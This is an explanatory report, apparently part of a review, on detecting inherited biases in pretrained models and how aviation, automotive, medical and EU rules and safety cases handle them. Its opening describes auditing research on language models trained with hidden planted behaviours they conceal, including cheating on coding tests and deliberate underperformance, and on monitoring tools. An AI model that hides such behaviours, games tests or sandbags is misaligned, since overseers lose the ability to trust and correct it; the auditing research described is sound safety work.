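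AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some models favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to admit to their behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

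| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Also a helper that writes many openings of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Also a helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Also a helper that supplies the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Also a tool that shifts the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |

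The three best tools work without access to the model's internals, but they require control over the format of the model's input, which an online service may not allow. Tools that read or changed internal values helped only with some models. When the researchers had planted the behaviour through written descriptions and used the weaker of two methods to train the models not to admit it, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, they lowered it by nearly 4 points.

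Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, but they helped considerably with one model that argued against AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this behavior in one of 16 runs through conversation alone and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder, which had flagged features related to regulation. When given a tool that supplied either plain text or first words, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with either tool. Agents sometimes had the right clue but could not use it. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder flagged features related to programming competitions, yet the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

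Sheshadri and colleagues cite a different auditing game in which ordinary querying was not enough to identify the models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Newer tools translate a model's internal values into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One turns a list of internal values h into a written explanation, and the other tries to recover h from the explanation alone. Training minimises

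‖h − recovered h‖²,

so it rewards explanations that preserve the information in h. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the values. Agents equipped with this tool investigated the model that Marks and colleagues had built. They identified the root cause of its behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without its training data, which earlier work had depended on. That is encouraging for users of open-weight models, who rarely have the data. The explanations can contain false details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the text, although the general theme is usually right.

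Auditors also raise false alarms, which AuditBench cannot measure because every model in it has a planted behaviour. Liu and Yang (2026) included clean models in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, and had GPT-6 Astra audit every model three times. The auditor could only submit invented patients and read the predictions.

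The auditor found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest planted reversal. Access to the weights made almost no difference in the two cases where Liu and Yang tried it. The auditor's written formula explained 95.1% of the variation in the models' predictions with the weights and 94.7% without them.

But the auditor also reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 runs on clean models, and on average it listed more problems for clean models (17.3) than for flawed ones (10.0). Overall, 60% of its checkable reports failed a check that the researchers had set in advance. Most of these described something that was in the model but too small to pass, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The order of the auditor's reports was useful, because it listed the planted flaw first in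 68 of the 69 successful runs.

Liu and Yang wrote a short program to find the flaws. It found all 24, and none of its reports failed the check. The program was written to look for those kinds of flaw and used the same measurements as the check, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Still, a simple script may be enough for a firm that already knows which kind of bias it is worried about.

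### How far planted biases resemble natural ones

The high success rate on the stroke models probably overstates how well an auditor would do on a pedestrian detector. Each stroke model has 25 inputs, while a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The planted flaws were also large. Many shifted a patient's log-odds by a full unit, which changes a predicted risk of 50% to 73% or 27%. The natural biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found moved decisions by only a few percentage points. The prompt also listed the three kinds of problem to report, so the study doesn't show what the auditor would find without that hint.

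Planted behaviours in language models may also be unusually easy to find because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model, while a behaviour that develops over the whole of training may be spread more widely. Success also depends heavily on how the behaviour is planted. Across all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which type is closest to a natural bias.

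AuditBench's models are in one respect harder to audit than natural cases, because the researchers trained them to conceal what they do, and most models with accidental biases have had no such training. But a model can often describe a planted behaviour, which is why so many tools try to get the model to reveal it. A detector that relies on zebra crossings cannot describe anything, and a language model may be just as unable to report that it prefers formal writing.

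These methods have also found biases that nobody planted. Such findings give more direct evidence, although no one can calculate a success rate for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The translated internal values suggested that the model had treated slight, irrelevant cues as signs that English was not the user's first language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. However, people had already noticed the strange answers, and the researchers needed the training data to confirm the cause.

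The auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships in Liu and Yang's clean models, which nobody had tampered with. Only 11% of these held in patients from a later period, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships. Liu and Yang conclude that much of what a flexible model contains beyond the established risk factors is noise. Clean models may therefore contain many small accidental dependences, which makes it hard to decide which ones deserve attention.

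In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for problems they do not mention and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their stated reasoning may reveal less. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

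Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal values into text. But Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. For now, a firm can reasonably use them to generate suspicions and investigate known faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published trained versions for several popular open models, so the firm would not need to build its own.

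### When a search finds nothing

How much reassurance a firm can take from an unsuccessful search depends on how often the search would have found a bias if there were one. Suppose the firm thinks there is a probability p that its model has a serious bias of some kind, and its method detects such biases with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the remaining probability is

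p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

With p = 50% and d = 85%, the rate at which Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline detected planted biases, the probability falls to 13%. With d = 22%, the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, it falls only to 44%. For a bias the method can't detect, such as one the proposing model never generates, it stays at 50%. These calculations assume that success rates for planted biases apply to natural ones, which nobody has established.

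Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind expects that tools for searching a model's internals will be able to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Such tools could also miss a bias that is spread across thousands of features.

A search gives firmer evidence about the properties it tested. A firm can be 95% confident that adding a zebra crossing changes its detector's answer in less than about 1% of similar scenes if it adds one to 300 varied street images and the answer never changes. In the invented loan example, a test with 1,000 applications and a threshold set for testing 50 properties would usually miss an effect of one or two points. To show what its search has ruled out, the firm therefore has to record which properties it varied, how many examples it used and how small an effect it could have detected.

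## What safety standards ask of a reused model

A firm that has searched its detector for biases still has to convince whoever approves the product. Regulators and standards bodies expect a long list of records and checks for images the firm collected itself, but their expectations are much less settled for the data used to pretrain a downloaded backbone, which the firm never had. Aviation authorities have addressed reused models most explicitly, while the documents for cars and medical devices and the EU's AI Act each cover part of the problem.

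These documents also differ in legal force. The AI Act is binding law, the main AI safety specification for cars is voluntary, and much of what the aviation and medical regulators have published on the subject is guidance or a draft.

### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. The paper is not binding, but applicants can use it to prepare for certification until formal rules exist. For many of the paper's objectives, EASA describes the methods it expects to accept.

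Makers of conventional aircraft software write requirements and trace the source code back to them. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) points out that this doesn't work for machine learning, because training produces the detailed design and nobody can trace that design directly to a functional need. EASA's alternative, learning assurance, relies on evidence about the data and the training process as well as tests of the finished model.

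Suppose the firm adapts its pedestrian detector to warn pilots about people on a taxiway. It would first describe the operational design domain as a set of parameters with ranges, such as time of day, image brightness and the blur that vibration causes in the camera. It would then write data requirements covering where the images came from, what happened to them before they reached the final dataset, how accurate the labels are, whether the images represent the whole domain, and how independent the test set is of the training set.

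The firm would also have to keep its datasets, and the software that transforms them, under formal change control. This could prevent failures like the one in Kauffmann and colleagues' factory inspection software, which missed far more defects because of a change in how images were shrunk. Under EASA's approach, the firm would have to treat such a change as a change to the product, even if it arrived with a routine software update.

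After training, the firm tests the model twice, first as a trained network and then as it runs on the aircraft's hardware. In the last step, which EASA calls "verification of verification", the firm confirms that it defined the domain appropriately, that the datasets met their requirements and that the test data covered the whole domain.

### Checking that the data are complete

EASA suggests, among other methods, dividing the domain into cells and counting the images in each. Six parameters with four ranges each give 4⁶ = 4,096 cells. If a cell is empty, such as dusk with heavy blur and low contrast, the firm knows to collect images for it. EASA acknowledges that completeness has to be judged case by case, which usually takes extensive expert work, and that nobody can codify every possible background in an image.

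That concession matters because backgrounds are a common source of spurious features. Counting the images in each cell can show a shortage of night images, but not that most people in the night images are standing on painted markings, unless the markings are one of the parameters.

Another suggested method is to compare datasets, for example to check that the test data resemble the training data. But this won't reveal an accidental correlation that the datasets share, such as the link between people and a supplier's compression. Keeping the datasets independent doesn't solve this either, if that only means they share no images.

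EASA lets an applicant that uses open-source data, or buys data under a contract, start its trace later than the original collection, provided it explains how the data was managed up to that point. For night images bought from a supplier, the firm could start from the delivery and obtain an account of the supplier's processing, from which it might well learn of the compression. This is much harder to do for a billion web images that a laboratory used years earlier to train a backbone.

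### Covering every pair of conditions

EASA expects the final check to confirm that the applicant measured performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", where ODD stands for operational design domain. For n parameters, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2.

Ten yes-or-no parameters make 45 pairs. Each pair can take four combinations of values (such as dark and wet, dark and dry, light and wet, light and dry), so there are 180 pairwise combinations to cover, compared with 1,024 combinations of all ten parameters.

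The saving in images is much greater than these figures show, because each image counts towards all 45 pairs. If every value is equally common and the parameters are independent, a quarter of the images fall into any given combination of two values. About 1,200 images would then provide 300 cases of each, compared with 307,200 images for 300 cases of every full combination. Rare conditions require more images. If two independent conditions each apply to one person in ten, both apply to one in a hundred, and the firm would need to sample about 30,000 people at random to find 300 such cases. EASA's text sets no number of cases for each pair, so an applicant could claim coverage with far fewer than 300.

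Testing pairs would have exposed the gap that Li and colleagues found between women and men at night, as long as gender was among the parameters. It can also reveal a weakness that depends on three conditions, though less clearly. Suppose a detector misses 30% of women at night in rain but 1% of everyone else, and it rains in a tenth of the images. Among women at night, the miss rate would be

0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039,

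or about 12 misses in 300 cases instead of 3. Most testers would investigate that.

A condition missing from the list is a bigger problem. A detector that relies on compression could pass all 45 comparisons if the test images contain the same accidental correlation as the training images. Adding compression as an eleventh parameter creates only ten more pairs, so testing for it takes little extra work once somebody suspects it. The methods for proposing such conditions therefore belong at the point where the firm and its experts decide which parameters define the domain.

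### EASA's objectives for reused models

Section 3.1.13 of the Concept Paper covers model reuse, including open-source and commercial pretrained models. EASA warns that a model reused for a different task or domain may perform badly. It lists data quality, explainability and documentation among the difficulties, then sets three objectives.

The first, RU-01, is an impact assessment done before the model is built into anything. The applicant compares the old and new intended behaviour, operational design domains and performance requirements, and checks licences and whether adequate technical documentation is available. The documentation needed depends on how critical the system is.

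This comparison makes sense for a model that another company built for a similar product. It is difficult for a general backbone, because many pretraining datasets have no defined task or stated operating conditions. The firm can describe its taxiway in detail but has no original domain to compare it with.

RU-02 requires a functional analysis to confirm that the model suits the new system's requirements. RU-03 requires the applicant to analyse unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. Developers can often switch off an unused function in conventional software because it is a separate piece of code, but a network's abilities are rarely so separate. For example, removing the head of an image classifier stops it from labelling a thousand kinds of object but leaves the features it used to distinguish them.

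In the research so far, Kauffmann and colleagues came closest to deactivation when they removed CLIP's text-sensitive feature maps, but they could do this only because they already knew about the flaw. An undiscovered bias would not appear on any list of the model's used or unused functions.

EASA then distinguishes between using a ready-made commercial model and adapting a pretrained one by transfer learning, which includes fine-tuning.

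| | Ready-made model | Pretrained model adapted to a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Functional analysis and deactivation | Required | Required for the original model |
| Data the applicant must manage | A test set | Training, validation and test sets for the new task |
| Objectives for the learning process | Seven can rest on the supplier's documentation | All 15 apply |
| Separate objective for the original training data | None | None |

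For the ready-made model, the applicant relies heavily on the supplier's documentation to show that the seven learning objectives were met. If the documentation isn't good enough, those objectives apply to the applicant directly. The applicant can hardly produce evidence about training it didn't do, on data it doesn't have, so it would have to obtain more information from the supplier, retrain the model or choose another one.

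All 15 learning objectives apply to the firm with the downloaded backbone, but it is unclear whether they cover the original training or only the fine-tuning. The more natural reading is that they cover only the fine-tuning, because the datasets the applicant must prepare are the ones it will use in the rest of the process. On that reading, a firm that fine-tunes a model is asked less explicitly about the original training than one that uses a model unchanged. Yet Salman and colleagues found that fine-tuning can leave an inherited bias in place.

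EASA's reasons for allowing transfer learning are also somewhat optimistic. EASA notes that early layers can learn simple features, such as edges and colours, that might not be specific to one dataset or task, and that developers generally freeze these layers. But early layers can also contain faults, which freezing preserves. The text-sensitive maps that Kauffmann and colleagues removed from CLIP were in an early layer.

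The objectives are stricter when an applicant moves an approved system. To use a function approved for one airport at another, the applicant has to collect data for the differences and repeat most of the learning objectives. EASA doesn't expect such a move to add any new parameters to the domain. The pathology studies are a reason for caution about that expectation. Classifiers often did worse at hospitals they had not trained on, because of differences in scanners and dyes that a description of the medical task would not mention. Airports may differ in similar ways, for example in their cameras or floodlights.

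### Does self-supervised pretraining count as unsupervised learning?

The Concept Paper restricts unsupervised learning to the least critical items. In aviation, developers give each item an assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The restriction is understandable because, as EASA points out, it is harder to define the domain and recognise unusual data without labels.

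But most large backbones now learn at least partly without labels, and firms then fine-tune them with labels. The passage on transfer learning doesn't distinguish between backbones trained with labels and those trained without. If the pretraining counts as unsupervised, firms could use a taxiway detector built on DINOv2 only for the least critical functions, however carefully they fine-tuned it. If only the last stage of training counts, a developer could avoid the restriction by taking any self-supervised network and training one small layer on labelled images.

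Neither reading fits the evidence very well. Kauffmann and colleagues' fish experiment suggests that the type of pretraining affects the finished classifier even when the last stage uses labels, which is a reason not to consider the last stage alone.

Ramos and colleagues found that self-supervised networks were the least affected by compression and camera traces, and Ranjit and colleagues found that these networks kept fewer of their gender associations after fine-tuning. A rule that excluded self-supervised backbones from more critical uses would push developers towards networks that are worse in both respects. It would be more useful to test how sensitive a particular backbone is to the conditions that matter for the product.

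### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, EASA took a step from guidance towards regulation with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the AI Act. According to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the rulemaking builds on Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, so the Concept Paper's approach to reuse may carry over into the eventual rules.

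The proposal creates one general framework for all of aviation, and a second proposal will connect it to the existing rules for each field. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the framework initially limits how critical an AI system can be and prohibits safety-related systems from learning in operation. Organisations would have to trace their data, keep datasets independent and manage bias. They would also have to ensure that training, validation and test data accurately represent the system's operating conditions.

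This last requirement can't sensibly apply to pretraining data. Hardly any of the web photographs used to pretrain a general backbone show a taxiway from a cockpit, and the backbone is useful because it has learned from a much wider range of images. But if the requirement covers only the firm's own data, it leaves out the data that shaped most of the network.

Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) mentions a planned extension to other techniques, including generative models. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026.

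In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how a developer selected and labelled its datasets and whether they are representative. It also states that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process that produced it. That principle should extend to pretraining. A regulator could start by asking the developer the same questions about the backbone's pretraining data, even if the developer doesn't know the answers.

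### The industry standard for aviation

Regulations usually state what an applicant must achieve, and industry standards provide an accepted way to achieve it. SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper about hardware for running neural networks, notes that the standard is expected to become a recognised way to comply with EASA's future rules.

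It is still a draft. In August 2025, the working group was dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting documents to follow in 2027.

The 2025 draft covers only supervised learning and models that stay fixed in operation. It excludes anything above assurance level C, the middle of five, or the equivalent levels for air traffic systems. As with EASA's restriction, it is unclear whether a supervised detector on a self-supervised backbone counts as supervised learning.

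SAE International and EUROCAE describe the approach in their draft standard as performance-based, meaning that it equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepts a certain rate of error. The draft also sets requirements for data quality and the development process. This helps because models that rely on different features can meet the same threshold.

### Road vehicles

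ISO/PAS 8800, released in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, though no law requires carmakers to follow it. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any fault. A detector that misses children because of how it was trained falls mainly under ISO 21448, since nothing in it has broken.

ISO/PAS 8800 defines a separate life cycle for datasets, from requirements and design through collection and verification to maintenance. Developers also carry out a safety analysis of the data, in which they look for insufficiencies in a dataset, work out how these could lead to wrong outputs and decide what to do about them. For the pedestrian detector, they might find that the street images include few children, conclude that this could cause missed detections, and then collect new data, use a better camera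 or restrict where the system operates.

The firm can do this for its own images, but to do it for the backbone, it would need to know what the pretraining data contain. Without that knowledge, it could still list the outputs that would be dangerous and test whether the finished detector produces them, though this only covers dangers somebody has thought of.

Car manufacturers often buy parts they didn't design. Under ISO 26262, a manufacturer and its supplier sign a development interface agreement, which sets out who does which safety work and what evidence each provides. A supplier can also develop a component without a particular vehicle in mind, as long as it states its assumptions about how buyers will use the component. The buyer then checks whether those assumptions hold.

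Both arrangements would suit a pretrained network from a company that wants carmakers as customers. A laboratory that publishes a network for researchers has signed no agreement and usually has no safety assumptions to state. A carmaker that uses the network has to either take responsibility for it as if it were the developer, or pay someone to supply a backbone that comes with the missing evidence.

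### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks about pretraining most directly. In its January 2025 draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for medical devices that contain AI, the FDA asks any manufacturer that used a pretrained model to specify the dataset used for pretraining and how it obtained the model. These are recommendations, so a manufacturer can propose another way to show that its device is safe and effective.

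The draft asks for much more about the data the manufacturer itself used, including how it collected them, how it established the correct labels and whether the patients represent those who will encounter the device. It also asks how independent the test data are from the development data, for example whether they come from completely different clinical sites. Using different sites is stricter than randomly splitting images from the same hospitals, and it could expose a model that relies on one hospital's dyes or scanner.

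Knowing the pretraining dataset also helps to establish that independence. Suppose a manufacturer tests its chest X-ray software on a public collection that the backbone's developers included in pretraining. Even if the manufacturer kept its own training and test images apart, the network would already have learned from the test images. Neither the manufacturer nor the FDA could check for this without the name of the pretraining dataset.

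The dataset's name is less helpful for finding biases. A manufacturer that used an ordinary ImageNet backbone can answer the FDA's question fully in one sentence. Salman and colleagues' fine-tuned networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, and they inherited biases. The FDA can use the name to identify published findings that might apply, but somebody still has to check the device for bias.

### The EU AI Act

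The AI Act sets binding data requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. The most relevant provision, which Waller reproduces in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, requires providers to examine their data for "possible biases that are likely to affect the health and safety of persons", as well as for biases that harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act therefore covers a detector that misses people in front of shop windows as well as one that misses members of a particular group.

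Article 10 also requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. It is debatable whether this includes pretraining data. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and most of the parameters in a fine-tuned detector got their values largely from pretraining, so a literal reading includes the web photographs. But a firm can't examine data it doesn't have, and the Act's list of technical documentation covers pretrained tools from third parties separately, requiring the provider to describe how it used, integrated or modified them.

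The Act also requires a company that supplies components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. This duty doesn't apply to someone who publishes a component under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

Suppliers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how they obtained and selected the training data and any methods they used to detect identifiable biases. They must give companies that build on the model a shorter account, which includes the data's type, origin and curation. Suppliers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

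A supplier that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights and information about the architecture and use, is exempt from the first two duties. It must still publish the summary and adopt the copyright policy. The exemption doesn't apply to the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk. For other open models, a firm can expect to learn roughly where the data came from, but these provisions give it no right to hear about the supplier's own checks for bias.

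The backbone in the pedestrian detector probably falls outside even these duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A network that only turns pictures into features generates none of these, so it does not qualify, whatever its size. If its developers published it under an open licence, they have neither a general-purpose supplier's duties nor a duty to sign an agreement with the firm.

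The AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU must take those requirements into account when it makes rules for AI safety components in these products. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as a response to this part of the Act.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, although suppliers have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market. The Commission's enforcement powers for these duties began on 2 August 2026. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a firm should check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

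### What a firm must show about data it never had

The answers depend partly on whether the document is law, a draft or a voluntary standard.

| Document | Status | What it requires about the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding law, applied in stages | An examination for biases, if pretraining data count as training data; otherwise a description of how the firm used the model |
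| EU AI Act, open general-purpose models | Binding on the supplier | A public summary of the training content |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance, not binding | Adequate documentation of the model; no separate objective for its original data |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Representative training data, probably meaning the firm's own |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft of a voluntary standard | Unclear, since only supervised learning is in scope |
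| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published voluntary specification | A safety analysis of datasets, which the firm can carry out only for data it can examine |
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | Recommendations | The name of the dataset and how the firm obtained the model |

The firm could satisfy the FDA's request by naming a dataset, and much of EASA's by providing good documents from the supplier. Neither would show that the backbone is free of dangerous bias. The broadest reading of the AI Act comes closest to requiring a search for such bias, but a firm would find it almost impossible to comply if it used an open-weight model whose developers had not released the training data.

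That reading would favour fully open models, because a firm can search their training data for known problems and document the results. But a fully open model would not necessarily be safer. A supplier that keeps its data private may have curated them better or tested the network more thoroughly, and an approval process that gives credit only for access to the data would not account for this.

The exemptions for open-source developers make sense, because a university group that publishes a network can't reasonably take on the paperwork of every company that might download it. But when a company builds a safety-critical product on that network, it can't examine the original training data, and the developer doesn't have to explain them. An assessor who wants evidence about the inherited part of the product then has to test the fine-tuned model under conditions that neither the developer's nor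 the company's data were chosen to represent.

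## Building a safety argument when some biases remain unknown

The firm presents its evidence to an assessor in a safety case, where an unknown bias leaves a visible gap. Suppose the firm's detector triggers emergency braking, and the top claim is that the braking system is acceptably safe in a car on city streets at up to 50 km/h. The firm argues that this claim is true if six narrower claims are true.

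| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The firm has identified the dangerous failures and set suitable limits for them | Hazard analysis; maximum rates for missed pedestrians and unnecessary braking |
| The street images represent the operating conditions and have accurate labels | Data log; image counts for each pair of conditions; label inspections |
| The finished detector meets the limits, overall and for every listed subgroup | Results on an independently collected test set |
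| The pretrained model has no dangerous bias | None available |
| The rest of the car copes with the remaining misses | Analysis of the tracking software; tests of a second sensor |
| The firm will notice if any of these claims stops being true, and will act | Monitors, thresholds and planned responses |

The test results can't fill the gap, because they cover only the conditions and subgroups that somebody listed. The gap also weakens the claim about the rest of the car. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software loses an object after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If a detector missed objects in 10% of frames, independently each time, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be 0.1¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion. This calculation doesn't apply to a detector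 that misses someone because of the shop window behind them, since it may well miss them in all 14 frames.

Nobody can support the claim about the pretrained model directly, because it covers every property an image can have, including those nobody has thought of, and a test of one property reveals little about the others. A search that found nothing is not enough either. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases based on a developer's failure to find any fault in an AI system. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the case.

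The firm therefore has to replace the claim with a weaker one, that any bias the detector has inherited is unlikely to cause a collision in the stated conditions. Several measures can support this weaker claim, but none covers every bias.

### Narrowing the conditions and retraining

The simplest measure is to restrict when and where the system operates. A daylight-only system would avoid the night-time gap in detection between women and men that Li and colleagues found in pedestrian detectors. Restrictions also help against unknown biases, because a test set of a given size covers a larger share of the scenes that remain. But they do nothing about a bias that acts within the permitted conditions, such as one involving shop windows.

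The car also has to recognise when it has left those conditions. This is fairly easy for darkness and harder for fog. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested whether the features of pretrained networks can reveal fog in street images. With the same detection method on one set of images, a CLIP network reached an AUC of 0.78 and a DINOv2 network only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. DINOv2 is trained to ignore many changes in image quality, which may make it a good backbone but poor at detecting fog. Using a simple moisture sensor to detect fog would avoid adding a second pretrained network with biases of its own.

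Retraining every layer on varied images can weaken an inherited bias, but it can also leave the bias in place, especially if the relevant feature never appears in the new images. The firm therefore still needs to test the finished detector.

### Changing one thing at a time

Hu and Prakash propose generating such tests automatically. A program creates a realistic street scene and runs the detector on it. It then renders every combination of selected regions, with the rest of the scene masked out. It can also vary the lighting, shadows, weather and road surface. Differences between the detector's answers on the full scene and the simplified versions point to the conditions that cause mistakes.

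Suppose a scene contains a pedestrian, a zebra crossing, a shop window and a parked car. These four regions have 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty combinations. Showing each combination under three kinds of lighting and three kinds of weather gives 135 images. The pedestrian appears in 72 of them, half with the shop window and half without. If the detector misses the pedestrian in most of the 36 images with the window but in few of the 36 without it, the window is the likely cause.

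Hu and Prakash score the detector with mean average precision, a standard measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. They call the score on the simplified images "context accuracy". A rare failure may not show up in an average, so the firm should also count how often each change makes the detector stop detecting a pedestrian. The firm can use the same images to check whether the detector's behaviour changes when engineers store its parameters less precisely to fit a small chip.

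The procedure is a proposal, and Hu and Prakash report no test results. They expect the simplified images to produce confident, reliable answers, but a detector that is bad at recognising children could miss a child in both versions, and comparing the two would not reveal the error. Because the program sets the child's position, the firm should compare both answers with that position. A detector may also respond to traces that generated images carry and camera images lack, so the firm should confirm important findings with real photographs. The program is also limited to varying what somebody has built into it.

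### Two detectors with a shared blind spot

Another option is to add a second detector and brake if either one finds a pedestrian. If each misses 1% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss the same person with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 0.01%. Now suppose that half of each detector's misses come from a shared bias that makes both fail on the same 0.5% of pedestrians. Their other misses are independent and coincide only about 0.0025% of the time. Together the detectors miss about 0.5% of pedestrians, fifty times as many as the first calculation suggests. Among a million pedestrians, that is about 5,000 people instead of 100. Halving each detector's other misses would hardly change this figure.

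Reliability engineers describe such cases with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause disables the whole redundant group. In this example it is 50%. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default model of shared failures in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, express the same problem through the correlation ρ between two detectors' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For a small miss rate p,

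probability that both miss ≈ ρp + p².

The shared bias in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.01 would double the joint miss rate, from 0.01% to 0.02%.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher correlations in pairs of small networks they trained to recognise handwritten letters and objects in CIFAR-10 photographs. The correlations were 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs when both networks had the same training data, and about 0.58 and 0.65 when they had separate data. Changing the network's design or its starting parameters made almost no difference. These networks made far more mistakes than a usable pedestrian detector would, and some handwritten letters are ambiguous to anyone, so the figures may not apply to the firm's product. They do show that separate data and designs don't guarantee independence.

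A strong dependence is easy to detect if the test includes the situations in which the bias acts. Among 3,000 pedestrians, the independent detectors would jointly miss 0.3 on average, and those with the shared bias about 15. Ruling out a weak dependence takes far more data. To show that the pair jointly misses no more than 0.01% of pedestrians, the firm needs to test about 30,000 without a joint miss. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, proving that the correlation is low enough takes about 27,000. So although a second detector can make the car much safer, the firm needs almost as much data to prove that it does by testing each detector separately and arguing that they are independent.

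### How often related models fail together

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured joint errors for 21 pairs of detectors in a driving simulator. It reports how often both detectors were wrong about an object and how often at least one was. Half the sum of these two rates is the pair's average error rate. If the errors were independent, we would expect a joint error rate no higher than the square of that average.

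| Pair | Both wrong | At most, if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 3.6% | 4.1 |
| YOLOv8n and RetinaNet | 10.0% | 2.9% | 3.5 |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 8.7% | 2.8% | 3.0 |
| FCOS and YOLOv11n | 7.2% | 3.1% | 2.3 |

The two models from the YOLO family failed together most often. But RetinaNet and FCOS, which share a ResNet-50 backbone, failed together less often than RetinaNet and YOLOv8n, which have different designs. Some joint errors probably come from objects that are hard for any detector, such as distant ones. The figures also include false detections, so they are not miss rates for pedestrians.

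Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested shared pretraining more directly. They divided the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected from independent errors. This ratio would be about 50 for the two detectors with the shared bias. They trained one classifier to recognise earrings in photographs of celebrities and another to recognise necklaces. Pairs trained from scratch had the highest ratio, although the researchers had expected pairs built on CLIP to fail on the same people more often. They suspect that the networks trained from scratch learned the peculiarities of the small celebrity dataset, and that CLIP's much broader pretraining helped to counteract this.

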